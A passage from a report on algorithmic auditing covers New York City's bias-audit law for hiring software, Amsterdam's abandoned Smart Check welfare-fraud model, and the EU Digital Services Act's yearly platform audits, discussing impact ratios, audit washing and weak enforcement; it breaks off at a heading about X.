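The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, if the output will "substantially assist or replace" human judgment in hiring or promotion. It can also cover software that only sorts applicants at an early stage, even when a person makes the final choice.

The council did not define "substantially assist", but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined it narrowly in its final rules of April 2023. Employers need an audit only if they rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other single criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies to an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each. If the employer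 uses the same software but holds only one interview and gives it 60%, the law doesn't apply.

Industry had lobbied for this. For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft. Civil society groups often asked the department to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry wanted to keep it. An earlier draft had also covered software that employers used to "modify" or overrule a human conclusion, and the final version kept only overruling. But the department also widened the range of computing techniques that count and tightened the rules on independence.

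The first draft of the rules required only that auditors have had no part in using or developing the tool. The final rules also exclude anyone who distributed it, anyone who works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, and anyone with a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer can still choose the auditor and pay the fee.

Before using the software, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and the results for each. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but it doesn't have to cover age or disability. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it and explain how to ask for another selection process, though it doesn't have to provide one.

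A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### The impact ratio

Auditors must calculate each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of the group's applicants whom the employer moves forward. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 60 of 200 men and 12 of 50 women, the rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's impact ratio is 24/30, or 0.80.

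American regulators have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. They generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group, and the employer then has to justify the method. The ratio alone can't prove or rule out illegal discrimination. Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but sets no threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

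The table shows how easily the example's ratio moves.

| Case | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 50 (24%) | 0.80 for women |
| One fewer woman selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 11 of 50 (22%) | 0.73 for women |
| 30 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them rejected women | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 0.50 for women |
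| 30 more applicants of unknown sex, all of them selected women | 60 of 200 (30%) | 42 of 80 (52.5%) | 0.57 for men |

One rejection takes the employer from the threshold to well below it. Even if the software selected women at the same 30% rate as men in the long run, there would be more than a one-in-five chance of it selecting 12 or fewer of 50 women. If there were ten times as many applicants, and the software selected 600 of 2,000 men and 110 of 500 women, the ratio would also be 0.73, but a gap that wide would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Readers therefore need the numbers of applicants as well as the ratio, and the final rules require employers to publish those numbers.

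The rules also let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless figures but hides the smallest groups. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. Small groups can also distort other groups' results. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that analysts normally choose the protected group before looking at the data, whereas the New York method compares every group with whichever did best. With a dozen or more combinations of race and sex, the best result is probably partly due to luck, and it makes all the others look worse.

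Missing data on applicants' race or sex can affect an audit's results more than chance does. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits the researchers could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Of these, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and some lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. The researchers worked out how far this could change the results. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the employer selected s, and x people are unidentified, the group's true selection rate lies between s/(n + x) and (s + x)/(n + x). The last two rows of the table apply this to 30 unidentified people.

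By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this case is extreme because it assigns every unidentified applicant to the same group. When they assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unidentified applicants the software selected, which the rules don't require.

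### Whose applicants, and what the ratio leaves out

Employers may share an audit that pools data from several users of the same software. An employer that has used the software must contribute its own data, but that data can be any share of the pool. Suppose one employer selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.50, while a larger one selects 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. Together they select 50% of men and 47.5% of women, a pooled ratio of 0.95, which the first employer could post on its website.

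Gerchick and colleagues found that audits of HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on.

Pooling also fails to account for the different ways employers use a score. For software that scores applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. But an employer with hundreds of applicants may interview only the top tenth, and two groups with equal shares above the median can have very different shares in the top tenth.

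Even a precise ratio from one employer's own data wouldn't show why the groups differ. The software may penalise something associated with being a woman, or the job advertisement may have attracted men with more experience. The selection rate can also reflect recruiters' decisions, since it counts people who moved forward after the employer used the software.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the software can identify good workers. Software that picked applicants at random would be useless, yet its impact ratio would be close to 1 in any large sample. The rules allow an audit to use "test data" when an employer lacks enough real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits in which the auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. This almost guaranteed near-equal results, regardless of how the software behaved.

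Researchers can test for cause by using matched CVs, as paired testers do. This has become easier with language models, the technology behind chatbots, because a model can process thousands of CVs that differ only in the name. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had several widely used models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than similarly qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

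Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that test conditions greatly affected the results. When they added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. Instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer prevented this.

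The two studies have conflicting results for Black men, so an employer can't assume that a published result holds for the instructions it gives a model. Both studies used models that companies have since replaced. But each study changed only the applicant's apparent identity, so readers can attribute the differences in results to it. A New York auditor can't do that from selection rates alone, though selection rates from real applicants do show what happened to the people who applied. A fairness advocate would want both kinds of evidence, but the law requires only the selection rates.

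### What employers published

To find out how many employers complied, Wright and colleagues enlisted 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as job-seekers would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mainly of companies that hire Cornell students, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work. In October and November 2023 the students searched the employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

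They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may use it in ways the rules don't cover. Some may have ignored the law, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can't tell which explanation applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that complied, but they don't know how many were required to. This uncertainty also makes it impossible to say whether the law has reduced discrimination.

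Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, most likely because employers with bad results kept them private. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues learned of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why. A company's lawyers might well advise against publishing low ratios, because they could help an applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines.

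Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection gives a less favourable picture, with at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of its 116 audits. This is compatible with the earlier figure, since one audit can contain twenty or more ratios and a single low one is enough. All the low ratios came from comparing racial groups or combinations of race and sex, and none from comparing men with women overall. In about two-fifths of the low results, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group, and the others showed no clear pattern.

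The law has given fairness advocates public figures, for named companies and tools, on how applicants of different races and sexes fare. A federal regulator would normally see such figures only after someone complained. Audits must also report results for combinations of race and sex, which exposes the kind of gap that Gender Shades found in face-analysis software. But the record is hard to use. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team could find no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year if the employer is still using the software.

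### The auditors' work

From July to December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on these audits or knew the field. Most of the auditors approved of the law's aims but thought it did not work well. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the others.

Auditors often found it harder to get the data than to analyse it. The law places duties on employers, but the software's vendor often holds the records. Some auditors had to press vendors for data, and others encountered confidentiality agreements between vendor and employer. One auditor said the guidance barely covered sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that "would give stellar results". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that an auditor may also leave out certain periods if the published report discloses the omission.

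When applicants had not stated their race or sex, some auditors guessed it from their names, although the city prohibits this. One client with no records of sex assumed that half its applicants were women, because half the population is. Such guesses can produce a complete table of impact ratios even though nobody knows how many applicants were classified correctly.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor may do for a client. Some gave advice on fixing bias alongside the audit. Others thought they would no longer be auditors if they advised a client, and two of these chose to sell help with preparing for audits instead, which they found more lucrative. One adviser argued, reasonably, that she could do a better audit after helping a client keep better records, but an auditor who has advised a client on its system then has to judge work that is partly her own. Some employers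 had even had another of their own departments do the audit, which the final rules do not allow.

The same argument had arisen over audits that vendors commissioned before the law existed. When ORCAA audited HireVue, it examined only what HireVue had asked it to. Pymetrics, a company that assessed job applicants with computer games, paid researchers at Northeastern University to examine its system. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues reported in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the company's code tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as the company claimed. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics.

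The auditors defended the arrangement by arguing that audits should be practical and constructive as well as independent, because companies would otherwise have little reason to let anyone in. This is a serious argument, since the Northeastern team could inspect the source code, whereas ProPublica never ran COMPAS. In return for access, the audit addressed only whether pymetrics applied its chosen fairness test correctly, which doesn't show that the games identify good workers. A reader who knew this could still learn something from the audit, but the danger is that a company will advertise the result as the answer to a broader question.

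### Audit washing

Audit washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. The auditor may answer a narrow question correctly, and the company may then present the result as proof of something broader. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) warned that without clear standards, outsiders would struggle to check claims that a system had been audited, and that such claims could make harm worse.

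Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor's New York audits declared tools to have "passed" even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool on anything. The law sets no pass mark, so no New York audit can establish that a tool has passed it. A vendor announced that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

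Stricter wording might have helped, but a written standard is not enough. Jin and colleagues studied DNA software that had a standard, but laboratories' tests could meet it without doing what its drafters intended. The software needs the number of people whose DNA is in a sample, which an analyst has to estimate. The drafters wanted laboratories to test the analyst and the software together. Two of the five reports describe tests in which the laboratory gave the software the true number, which nobody knows in a criminal case.

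Estimating the number of people in a sample is a source of error. In one of the New York City medical examiner's tests, analysts underestimated that number in 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then sometimes failed to link a person to a sample that contained their DNA. According to the report, a trained analyst would notice such odd results and correct them, but the laboratory had not tested whether analysts do. Jin and colleagues read the standard as permissively as they could. Only one of the five reports claims to comply with it, and three predate it. The study therefore shows what the standard's wording allows, but can't show that the standard made anyone's testing worse.

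The laboratories tested software without the analyst's mistakes, and New York's auditors can similarly test a score without the cut-off an employer will apply. In both cases, the untested part affects what happens to someone. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify the minimum tests and who must do them, and that drafters consult people other than the standard's users, who tend to want flexibility. In New York, that would mean consulting job applicants, whose interests did not seem to drive the audits, according to Groves and colleagues.

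### Enforcement and the state's review

Accountability advocates found the larger gaps. The law doesn't require employers to fix or abandon software that an audit shows is biased, and it places no duties on the vendor that could fix it. Applicants can sue under other discrimination laws, but they can't sue an employer for skipping the audit. That leaves the city's department as the body that could demand an explanation and impose a penalty.

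In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who examines how public bodies perform, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test complaints through the city's telephone helpline. Most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

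The staff also checked the department's own review of 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). They involved the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and the publication of results. Nobody had fully investigated them, so they are not proven breaches. The review also could not detect employers that should have published an audit but did not, because all 32 companies were on researchers' lists of employers that had published one. If lawbreaking is common, most of it would be among the employers the review could not detect.

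The department had relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Complaints work poorly for this because applicants can't see how much weight an employer gives to a score, so they can't tell whether the software needed an audit. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

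The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking of them, checks on whether employers renew their audits each year, and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a way to look for violations that no one had reported, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

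These promises could improve the audits that employers already publish, but unless someone complains, they would do little about employers that publish nothing. In *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper nonetheless advised clients to prepare for a stricter approach, noting that the Comptroller had called enforcement "ineffective". In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology still cited the law as a warning to legislators elsewhere, because its scope seemed too narrow to have changed employers' behavior much.

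## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model: tested for bias, and opposed by the people it would judge

In 2019, Amsterdam officials began building Smart Check, a model for picking out welfare applications to investigate. The city would cancel it if they couldn't correct its bias, a stricter condition than in New York, where employers may keep using hiring software after an audit shows unequal results. The officials tested the model several times and gave it up in November 2023. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients had told them to stop, and its objections went well beyond the model's error rates.

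MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the project in 2025. The technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Most of the interviews are in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article.

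The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. A court in The Hague had already ruled another fraud-detection system, SyRI, unlawful in 2020, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

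### How the model worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser. Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's initial check, so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, because anyone who is overpaid has to return the money. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

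The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which scores each fact about an applicant separately and adds up the results, so staff can see what raised a score. Smart Check used 15 facts, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

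The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged one group more often than another, the model could learn to do the same. The city also admitted that staff had applied the label "investigation-worthy" subjectively. More than half of the training cases carried that label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were far more common than among people on benefits overall.

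### The first bias tests

The city chose to compare groups by false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials reasoned that a needless investigation was the main harm and that groups should bear it equally. The measure differs from the false positive rate in the COMPAS dispute, which divides by only the people in the group who had done nothing wrong.

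As with COMPAS, the choice of measure affected which group seemed worse off. The first version of Smart Check wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch ones and 33.3% of the non-Dutch ones.

In May 2022 the city ran this version on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which governments rarely do before replacing staff with software. The table shows which groups each process, including the later live pilot, wrongly flagged more often.

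| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First version of the model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected version, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Corrected version, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

To correct the first version, the developers reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data held 100 applicants of Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating, and 100 of non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as about 0.83, both groups end up with 50. The remaining Western applicants then count as about 0.83 each and the remaining non-Western applicants as 1.25, which keeps each group's total at 100. In the reweighted data, nationality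 no longer predicts whether an applicant is worth investigating.

In testing, this nearly removed the difference by nationality. The developers didn't try to correct any other difference, and men still fared worse. In the city's internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, told the reporters, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process." The city said in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and judged applications better than staff did.

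### Approval from experts, refusal from recipients

The city had also sought outside opinions. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, all approved the project.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned in a letter that reweighting by migration background might leave the model unfair to migrant women, for example, and that fixing this might leave it unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. A city can test only some of these combinations, and the smaller the group, the less the city can learn from the test.

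The Participation Council was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and it remained opposed after two more meetings. The city's account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam lists three objections. The council thought that treating age and similar facts as signs of fraud was discriminatory. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since it estimated that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. The council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it.

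Developers can act on the first objection by deleting variables, and the city dropped age and cut the number of facts the model used. The other two objections would have applied equally to a model with no measurable bias. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in it about the benefits system. That may be true, but proportionality is a standard legal question about state intrusion, and the council supported its answer with a figure.

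The elected city council had even less influence. Its members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, years after the city began working on it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were informing them rather than asking them to vote. The city abolished the Participation Council in 2024. A municipal regulation then created a new advisory council of benefit recipients and organisations that represent them (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025).

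### The live pilot

During the pilot in the spring and summer of 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. This time a flag could lead to an investigation, but an employee first checked whether the application warranted one, and a different employee made the final decision on benefits.

The correction did not last. The model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, the opposite of the first version's errors. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

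The extra investigations happened because the developers had trained the model on data full of problem cases, which made the threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. They could have raised it. Lighthouse found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The pilot's errors followed the same pattern as the caseworkers' earlier errors, and in both cases city employees decided which flags had been wrong, so their judgments might be part of the explanation, though nobody has shown this.

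Chance may also have contributed to the difference. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the gap would be about 22%. A gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both sexes alike. A pilot of this size could reveal a very large bias but not rule out a moderate one.

According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation of the pilot found that the model seemed to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The claim of fewer false positives conflicts with the journalists' account, in which the model flagged more people and was right about roughly the same share of them, so the number wrongly flagged must have risen. The journalists' account is more convincing because they published the underlying totals, which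 came from the city. Neither side had an ideal comparison, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot and could only be compared with earlier results.

Both accounts give the same reason why the city stopped. De Koning said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but in late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot showing "enormous bias". That month, De Zwart had also advised the city to stop, arguing that it had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The city council accepted the decision the following April. By the city's rough estimate, the project had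 cost €500,000, plus Deloitte's fee.

### What the journalists could check

The city's own tests ended the project. Lighthouse Reports had asked for the records in January 2023, and the city handed over documents, code and several versions of the model, which let the reporters score an invented applicant themselves. European privacy law barred the city from sharing real applicants' records, so the reporters wrote their own tests, and city staff ran them on the real data and sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, as far as it knows, this arrangement is a first.

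The totals covered eight ways of grouping applicants, three sets of data, and the model before and after correction. They confirmed the main results of the city's bias tests. They also showed that, among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents were more likely than others to be flagged, and that the correction for nationality had widened this gap. A city spokesperson confirmed after publication that the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

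The method depends on trust, because the city could have sent back false numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched confidential internal reports. It was more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier work, including how it had split cases between training and testing, though the discrepancies were small and did not change the findings. The reporters had much more access than ProPublica had to COMPAS, but less than an auditor who can inspect the records directly. Privacy law will often prevent outsiders from getting the records of public systems, so other cities could usefully copy the arrangement. *Applied and Filtered* reports that independent evaluations of such systems in use are still scarce.

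The journalists published their findings about a year and a half after the city had stopped. Their audit could show what had gone wrong, but it came too late to protect any applicant. Officials had known since early 2023 that reporters had the files, which may have made a biased model harder to defend.

### Did the testing make the model's use seem settled?

Some accountability advocates think that audits distract from deciding whether a system should exist. *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023), by the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry's power, quotes a question that audits tend to push aside: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" It also warns that people may confuse participation by affected communities with democratic control, and that consulting these communities may only make a project look legitimate. AI Now was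 writing mainly about large technology companies, but its argument applies at least as well to Amsterdam, because welfare applicants can't choose another provider.

Events up to the pilot support the argument. The Participation Council asked the city to abandon the experiment, and the city responded by changing the model's inputs. When the corrected version passed its bias test, de Koning treated the result as permission to continue. In its account, the city credits the council with a "crucial role" in development, although the council had withdrawn after six months and the city had rejected its main advice.

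The way the project ended, however, is evidence in favor of testing. The council had objected twenty months earlier without stopping the project, but a bad test result stopped the model within months. Groot Wassink could overrule a committee's view of what was proportionate much more easily than he could defend figures showing unequal treatment. Without the tests, the city might have kept using the model, and nobody would have known that caseworkers were biased too.

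But the city stopped because the model failed to meet the city's own standards. Had the pilot shown equal error shares and fewer investigations, officials would probably have expanded it without answering the objections from the recipients' council about privacy and democratic control. The testing made the decision to use Smart Check depend on its performance. To give the other objections equal weight, the city would have had to let elected members vote on the model's purpose before building it, or give the recipients' council a veto.

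In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) similarly asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. He argues that bias audits have become a ritual and that people accused by automated systems often lack a proper way to appeal. He concedes that it is hard to test whether small improvements to a system delay deeper reform. Amsterdam's case doesn't settle the question, because the city made no deeper reform after it dropped the model.

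The city went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and added that welfare recipients had always said so. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by 2025. Its decision not to use the model would be easier to defend if it also fixed the process the model was meant to replace.

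Bodaar told the reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. After publication, the city's spokesperson blamed national law for obliging municipalities to punish people and creating distrust. Researchers still disagree about what could make such systems acceptable. A study of benefit recipients, summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*, found that a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition. The study recommends involving vulnerable groups in development, but Amsterdam had done so and those groups opposed its model. Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, said in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can be established only after it has happened, and called it a difficult question whether governments should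 use algorithms to detect fraud at all.

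## The European Union's yearly audits of large online platforms

Amsterdam chose to test Smart Check and decided for itself how to respond to the results, but the largest online platforms in the European Union must follow the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. They must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they obey the law, and they must publish the findings. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can fine them for breaches. The auditor has to consider severe harm, discrimination and the company's own conduct, so this is the fullest attempt so far to serve safety, fairness and accountability advocates with one audit.

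The duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. They include services run by Meta, Google and X, the Chinese companies TikTok, AliExpress, Temu and Shein, and several pornography sites, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, far more than New York's penalty for a missing bias audit.

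### What the auditor has to check

Article 34 of the law tells each platform to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from its design, its algorithms or the way people use it. The platform must do this every year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The law lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression, children's rights and non-discrimination;
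- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they have identified. Article 37 requires an audit of their compliance with Articles 34 and 35 and with dozens of narrower duties, such as handling complaints and labelling advertisements.

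Discrimination is therefore within the audit's scope, but the law prescribes no measure of it comparable to New York's impact ratio. For example, a fairness advocate won't learn from an audit whether a platform wrongly removes posts in one dialect more often than in another unless the platform or its auditor decided to measure this.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor may not have sold the platform related services in the previous twelve months, may not sell it any in the following twelve, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. The auditor has a right to access the platform's data and premises and to get answers from its staff.

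For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and gives an overall opinion on the same scale. As the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains, an auditor whose opinion is not positive must recommend improvements. The platform replies in an "audit implementation report", which sets out how it will follow the recommendations or justifies doing something else.

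### Reasonable assurance

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules on method. A positive conclusion requires "a reasonable level of assurance" that the platform complied. Accountants use the phrase for high confidence that falls short of certainty. FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in 2024, defined reasonable assurance as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee". It is a stricter standard than limited assurance, where the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

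This works well enough for a duty such as publishing a contact address, because the auditor can look at the website. It is much less clear what an auditor should be confident of when the duty is to reduce risks to elections "effectively". Under the regulation, the platform supplies the benchmarks for judging its compliance, and the auditor may comment on them. Albert (2025) argues in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that in practice platforms largely set the standards for their own risk management.

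Different risks also need different evidence. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) assess the quantitative and qualitative methods that auditors could use. An auditor could estimate the share of illegal listings in an online shop by checking a random sample. Auditors can't sample "negative effects on civic discourse" in the same way, so they would need interviews, case studies or experiments, and would have to defend their judgment about what the results show overall.

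### The audit rounds since 2024

Nineteen services published the first audits in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the four largest accounting firms, carried out 17 of them. According to Tech Policy Press, the auditors found that companies complied with more than 85% of the requirements on average. KPMG (2026) compared the first two rounds and found that the share of positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79%, while the share of negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The rest were positive with comments.

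KPMG staff report in Compact (2026) that every first-round audit except Wikipedia's contained a negative conclusion. In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Only the pornography site Stripchat received a positive opinion, and only Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments.

Both sets of figures are right, because a single breach makes the overall opinion negative. If a platform had 70 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would pass them all only about 1% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, so the true chance of passing them all is higher, but the overall opinion still does little to distinguish a careless platform from a careful one with a minor lapse. The percentages, by contrast, can understate serious breaches, since a missing contact address counts as much as a failure to protect children.

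KPMG describes the second-round results as a steady improvement. It audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in the regime looking successful, and the figures could have another explanation. The three shares it reports add up to 100%, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a platform non-compliant with a duty one year and reaches no conclusion on it the next, the negative share falls even if the platform has changed nothing. At least one platform's results changed in this way.

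Platforms were still publishing the third round in December 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would endanger adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. FTI, its auditor, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub's refusal shows that a platform can leave a problem uncorrected for at least a year after a negative audit, although the auditor did challenge the company's reasoning in public.

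### Checking paperwork and testing algorithms

Few auditors went that far in the first round. Albert read all nineteen reports and found that, on Articles 34 and 35, auditors mostly checked procedures. They looked at whether the platform had a documented process, whether it had linked each risk to some measure, and whether its documents met the law's formal requirements. At least three auditors, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when a new feature calls for an extra risk assessment, but did not say whether a feature the platform had already launched should have had one.

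Albert acknowledges that auditors had no settled benchmarks in the first year. They could either make subjective judgments or hold back, and most held back. He adds that researchers have repeatedly struggled to work out which methods and evidence the auditors used, because the reports are so vague about them.

The reports take their form from financial auditing, in which managers make a statement and the auditor attests to it. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2024) on YouTube lists management's own determinations of which duties it had met, and X's (2025) second-round report also contains a management statement. This form works well for questions with a definite answer in the company's records, but less well for finding harms that management has not noticed.

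Recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, show the difference. The law requires platforms to explain the main factors these systems use and to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. An auditor can check both without learning what the system promotes. To find out, the auditor could set up accounts, have each watch a different kind of video, and compare what the platform then shows each one. The auditor could also use inside access to run the same comparison on real traffic.

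### Two findings about X

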